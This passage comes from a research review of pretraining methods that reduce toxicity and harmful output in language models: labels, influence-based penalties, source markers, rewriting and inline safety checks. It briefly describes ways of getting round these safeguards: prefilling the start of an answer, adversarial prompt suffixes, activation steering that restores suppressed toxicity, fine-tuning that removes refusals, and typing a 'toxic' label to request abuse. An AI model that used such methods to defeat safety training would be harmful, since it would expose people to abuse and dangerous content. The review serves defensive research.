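L = − Σᵢ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | earlier text)

Removing a document is equivalent to giving all its passages a weight of 0, whereas the exp(R/β) formula described earlier gives weights between 0 and 1. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used β = 1, so even a sentence with the highest possible toxicity score kept a weight of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. This may be why the formula reduced toxicity only slightly.

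They also tested unlikelihood training, which replaces log p with log(1 − p) for every token in a flagged sentence. The model then lowers its loss by making those tokens less likely.

All the models had 124 million weights and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. With ordinary training, unprompted output had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. Conditional training lowered this to 0.0011, the lowest of any method. It also slightly improved accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, while the other methods reduced accuracy. Unlikelihood training did especially badly. Filtering also did well on toxicity, and it did better than conditional training at writing Python code in a standard style. Conditional training made the output somewhat less varied.

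The labelled model held up better against an automated search for hostile prompts. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model drew replies with an average toxicity score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the labelled model. But scores for every method were still rising after ten rounds, so a longer search would probably have raised them further.

### Labels in plain language

A label can also be an ordinary sentence. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) used such labels with larger models at Nvidia in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They split their corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored each for toxicity with the Perspective API. They put a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before 90% of the samples that scored below 0.1, and a sentence with the opposite meaning before 90% of those that scored 0.5 or more. About two-thirds of all samples had no label.

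For comparison, they trained models on a filtered corpus, in which non-toxic samples replaced the 4.14% of samples that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The table gives the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts for models trained on 150 million samples.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary training | Filtered | Labelled, no instruction in the prompt | Labelled, with the non-toxic instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
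| 357 million | 35% | 30% | 33% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 37% | 31% | 34% | 14% |
| 8.3 billion | 35% | 28% | 30% | 11% |

Without the instruction, the labelled models were more toxic than the filtered ones at every size, but with it they were much less toxic. A stricter filter narrowed this gap without closing it. In a 357-million-weight model trained on fewer samples, replacing all text that scored above 0.35 lowered the toxicity probability from 36% to 23%, while labels plus the instruction lowered it to 15%.

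Some of this benefit may come from the instruction rather than the labels. The paper gives no result for an ordinary model with the same sentence in its prompt. In the Harvard experiment, a written instruction alone made the model trained on 10% 4chan text much less toxic, even though its training text had no labels.

Prabhumoye and colleagues also tried putting a toxicity score before the text. Using only two scores, "toxicity: 0.1" and "toxicity: 0.5", reduced the toxicity probability by 36% relative to ordinary training, while using the classifier's exact scores reduced it by only 7%.

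The evidence that labels preserve understanding is weaker. At 8.3 billion weights, labels raised the score for recognising offensive text from 54.7 to 61.7, but filtering also raised it, to 61.0. Guessing scores 50, so none of these models was good at the task. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering made models worse at identifying such text, but they fine-tuned their models for the task, while Prabhumoye and colleagues put 32 examples in the prompt instead.

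### Penalising the text that promotes abuse

Both studies relied on a classifier to decide which text was toxic. *IF-GUIDE* describes a method that instead estimates which training tokens make the model more likely to write toxic text. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one piece of training text counted slightly more. The score of a token is approximately

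S = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Training on a token moves the model's weights in the direction −∇L, which lowers the loss on that token. g_toxic is the average direction that makes a set of toxic replies more likely, and g_safe is the same for harmless replies. H adjusts for the curvature of the loss. A token gets a high score if training on it raises the likelihood of the toxic replies more than that of the harmless ones. Subtracting g_safe keeps common words and punctuation from scoring highly just because learning them helps the model predict all kinds of text.

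Simply removing the documents with the most influence on toxic replies worked badly. When the researchers removed half of the training examples this way, toxicity fell by a third, but perplexity rose by 21%. They had more success by selecting at most 2% of the tokens, including the immediate neighbours of high-scoring ones, and reversing their sign in the loss:

L = − Σ (other tokens) log p + Σ (selected tokens) log p

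This gives the selected tokens a weight of −1 in the loss, so the model lowers its loss by making them less likely. The results below are for Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The filters replaced the text they removed with clean text.

| Method | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34% | 85% | 18.7 |
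| Word filter | 26% | 64% | 18.5 |
| Toxicity filter, cut-off 0.25 | 20% | 51% | 18.6 |
| DPO after ordinary training | 17% | 69% | 19.1 |
| Influence-based penalty | 3% | 10% | 22.2 |

The penalty reduced toxicity far more than filtering did, but it made the model noticeably less fluent. The formula itself may be partly responsible. If a selected token's probability has already fallen from 1% to 0.01%, another hundredfold reduction still lowers the loss by 4.6, so training keeps pushing the probability down. The penalty in unlikelihood training, −log(1 − p), is almost zero at that point. Fluency suffered much less when the researchers applied their penalty while fine-tuning a finished model, with perplexity rising by 6.5% at most.

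Each training corpus had only a billion tokens, and the models trained on it for four epochs. The researchers expect that pretraining on more text would reduce the damage to fluency, but they did not test this.

They also conclude that the method prevents the model from learning toxic concepts, but one of their own tests suggests otherwise. When they shifted the activations in the model's last layer along a single direction, the toxicity probability rose to 100%. Similar shifts in the ordinary model raised it only to about 69%. The model seems to have learned toxic concepts and suppressed them, as in the DPO experiments of Lee and colleagues, and someone with access to the weights might be able to reverse the suppression. The penalised model did resist hostile prompts better than the ordinary and DPO models. Adversarial text added to the end of a prompt succeeded against it 22% of the time,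 compared with about 40% for the other two.

### Marking where text comes from

Labelling false claims is harder than labelling abuse, because someone first has to identify which claims are false. But a developer usually knows which website a page came from and can put the address in front of the text.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, reports experiments with synthetic facts that suggest labelling useful text could help. In one example, adding junk text to the training data cut the number of facts a model stored by a factor of 20. When the researchers put the same special token before every useful passage, the number fell by only a factor of 2. The model learned that the token marked useful text from the passages that followed it, without any explanation in the training data.

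Repeating the useful facts more often also helped, but less efficiently. A model trained on each useful fact 300 times among the junk stored only a third as much as one trained on each fact 100 times with no junk.

Mohri and colleagues argue that large models can cope with junk they recognise, which may explain how source markers could help. A marker placed before the first word identifies the kind of text, which a model might otherwise need several sentences to recognise.

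This is encouraging for misinformation, but a page that contradicts a true one poses a different problem from junk that takes up space. In the earlier experiments with tagged definitions, marking unreliable text only partly stopped the model from absorbing it. A source marker also misses false claims on reliable sites, as does any method that judges text by its publisher.

Fiction may be the easiest text to label, since a developer can often identify novels from a catalogue. Marking them as fiction would keep their dialogue and characters while giving the model a cue that the events are invented. None of these studies tested labels on novels, but doing so would take few resources.

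### Rewriting harmful pages

Rewriting takes more computation than labelling, but it lets a developer keep the subject of a page and change its message. Maini, Goyal and colleagues developed several rewriting methods in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), and Sam and colleagues later reused them. A language model with 8 billion weights rewrites harmful pages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger. It turns the worst pages into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a refusal, often with a safer suggestion.

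They also insert a warning tag at random positions in harmful text. During generation, a search procedure called SafeBeam uses the tag to detect continuations that are likely to be harmful. It keeps ten possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half after which the model assigns the tag the highest probability.

In the experiment described earlier, Sam and colleagues also tested when to introduce these methods. They started them immediately, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never, and trained the models only on safe text until then. With ordinary sampling, the base models were least likely to continue harmful prompts when the interventions started after 20% or 60%. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best. Korbak and colleagues similarly found that markers worked better when used from the beginning than when added later. A method that relies on a marker during generation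 probably works better when the model has had more training with that marker.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals. Starting after 20% gave the best protection with ordinary sampling, while starting immediately was again best with SafeBeam. Models that started earlier also trained on more rewritten text, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of amount. But more rewritten text did not always make a model safer, so timing probably matters too.

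Rewriting did not reduce general ability. The model whose training data included rewritten text from the start averaged 37.2% on seven tests, compared with 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text. On trivia questions, it scored 12.7%, compared with 6.0% for the safe-only model. Sam and colleagues attribute gains like this to the quality of the generated text.

### Adding a safety check to the text

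A corpus with no harmful statements can still teach a model what it needs to produce one. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using a small invented world of drugs and their effects. The model was allowed to say what a drug does, including that it causes heart failure, but not to answer someone who asked which drug would cause it in another person.

In one experiment, researchers removed every statement of the forbidden kind and trained a model with 135 million weights on data that included examples of refusals. The model refused direct requests. But when an attacker supplied the first word of its answer, it gave the forbidden information 30.6% of the time, because it had learned to reverse the permitted statements. After further training on harmless data, the rate rose to 43.2%. Rewriting the forbidden statements as warnings, instead of removing them, raised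 the two rates to 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73% to 54%.

Li and colleagues instead added a short verdict after every passage of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labelled each passage safe or unsafe and named the kind of harm in the unsafe ones. An end-of-text marker followed each unsafe verdict, so the model would learn to stop there. They added the same checks to the post-training examples. In the invented world, this lowered the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75% accuracy on permitted questions.

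They repeated the test with real web text, using 100 billion tokens and a model with 1.7 billion weights. They compared the model with safety checks to one with ordinary pretraining and safety post-training, and to SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*. All three refused nearly all direct harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the two comparison models complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, while the model with safety checks complied with 7%.

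That 7% depended on two measures taken by the developer. The team mixed about 30 of the original post-training examples into the attacker's data for all the models. For its own model only, it also started each reply with a marker that triggered the safety check. Without these measures, compliance rose from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning, and from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning. The method can therefore protect a model that a company runs on its own servers, but not one that people can download and retrain freely.

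Adding the checks during pretraining as well as post-training raised the share of unsafe replies the model caught from 80% to 91%, though it also slightly increased false alarms. The model also kept checking its own text for longer under harmful fine-tuning. These tests involved dangerous requests, so they don't show whether a model would detect rudeness in its own replies.

### Comparing the methods

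Developers can also add new text, such as the stories about well-behaved AIs discussed earlier, without needing a detector. For text already in the corpus, the choice between labelling, rewriting and removing it depends largely on what kind of detector is available and how often it makes mistakes.

| Method | What stays in the corpus | Detector needed | Cost of a detector error | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
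| Removal | Text that passes the filter | Classifier or word list | Useful text disappears | Near-chance biology scores in models with 6.9 billion weights |
| Good and bad labels | Everything | Toxicity classifier | The model avoids harmless text but still learns from it | Toxicity probability of 11%, against 28% with a mild filter (Prabhumoye and colleagues) |
| Source markers | Everything | None if the source is known | The model trusts or discounts the wrong source | Loss of stored facts cut from a factor of 20 to 2 (*Physics of Language Models*) |
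| Influence-based penalty | Everything, with up to 2% of tokens counting negatively | Examples of toxic and harmless replies | The model unlearns harmless wording | Toxic replies to toxic prompts cut from 85% to 10% (*IF-GUIDE*) |
| Rewriting | The subject, in new words | Harm classifier and a language model | The rewrite distorts a sound page | Fewer harmful continuations than with safe text alone (Sam and colleagues) |
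| Safety checks | Everything, plus verdicts | Safety classifier | The model stops at harmless text or ignores harm | 7% compliance after harmful fine-tuning, with the developer's help (Li and colleagues) |

The last column does not rank the methods, since the studies used different models, targets and tests.

### Misuse, bias and scale

Developers can use labels to ask a model for polite text, but other people can use them to ask for abuse, as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge. A company can strip special markers from what users type, but if the label is an ordinary sentence such as "This is a toxic post", anyone can type it. If the model's weights are downloadable, users can insert the special markers too. The added risk is probably modest for abusive language, because ordinary base models already produce it readily after a toxic prompt. It would be more serious for dangerous knowledge,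 which filtering can keep out of a model almost entirely.

Labels also inherit the classifier's biases. If the classifier scores African American English as toxic, the model will learn to avoid the dialect whenever a developer asks for "good" text, though it should still understand the dialect better than a model trained on filtered text would. A low cut-off can make this worse. Korbak and colleagues seem to have labelled a sentence "bad" if its toxicity score was above about 0.0006, so many of the "bad" sentences were probably harmless.

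Most of the models were also tiny. When a reader asked whether conditional training would work with billions of weights, Korbak and colleagues replied that they were not sure, but that its steady improvement with more data was weak evidence that it would. They also mention that Google got good results by labelling part of the pretraining data for its much larger PaLM 2. Results from the 8.3-billion-weight Nvidia model have since supported their guess.

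Neither Korbak and colleagues nor Prabhumoye and colleagues turned the models they trained on labelled text into assistants. A developer could put the "good" marker before every reply during post-training, but might find that ordinary post-training makes the model just as polite without any labels. To test whether the labels have a lasting effect, a developer could train one copy of a model with labels and one without, give both the same post-training, and then fine-tune both on abusive text.
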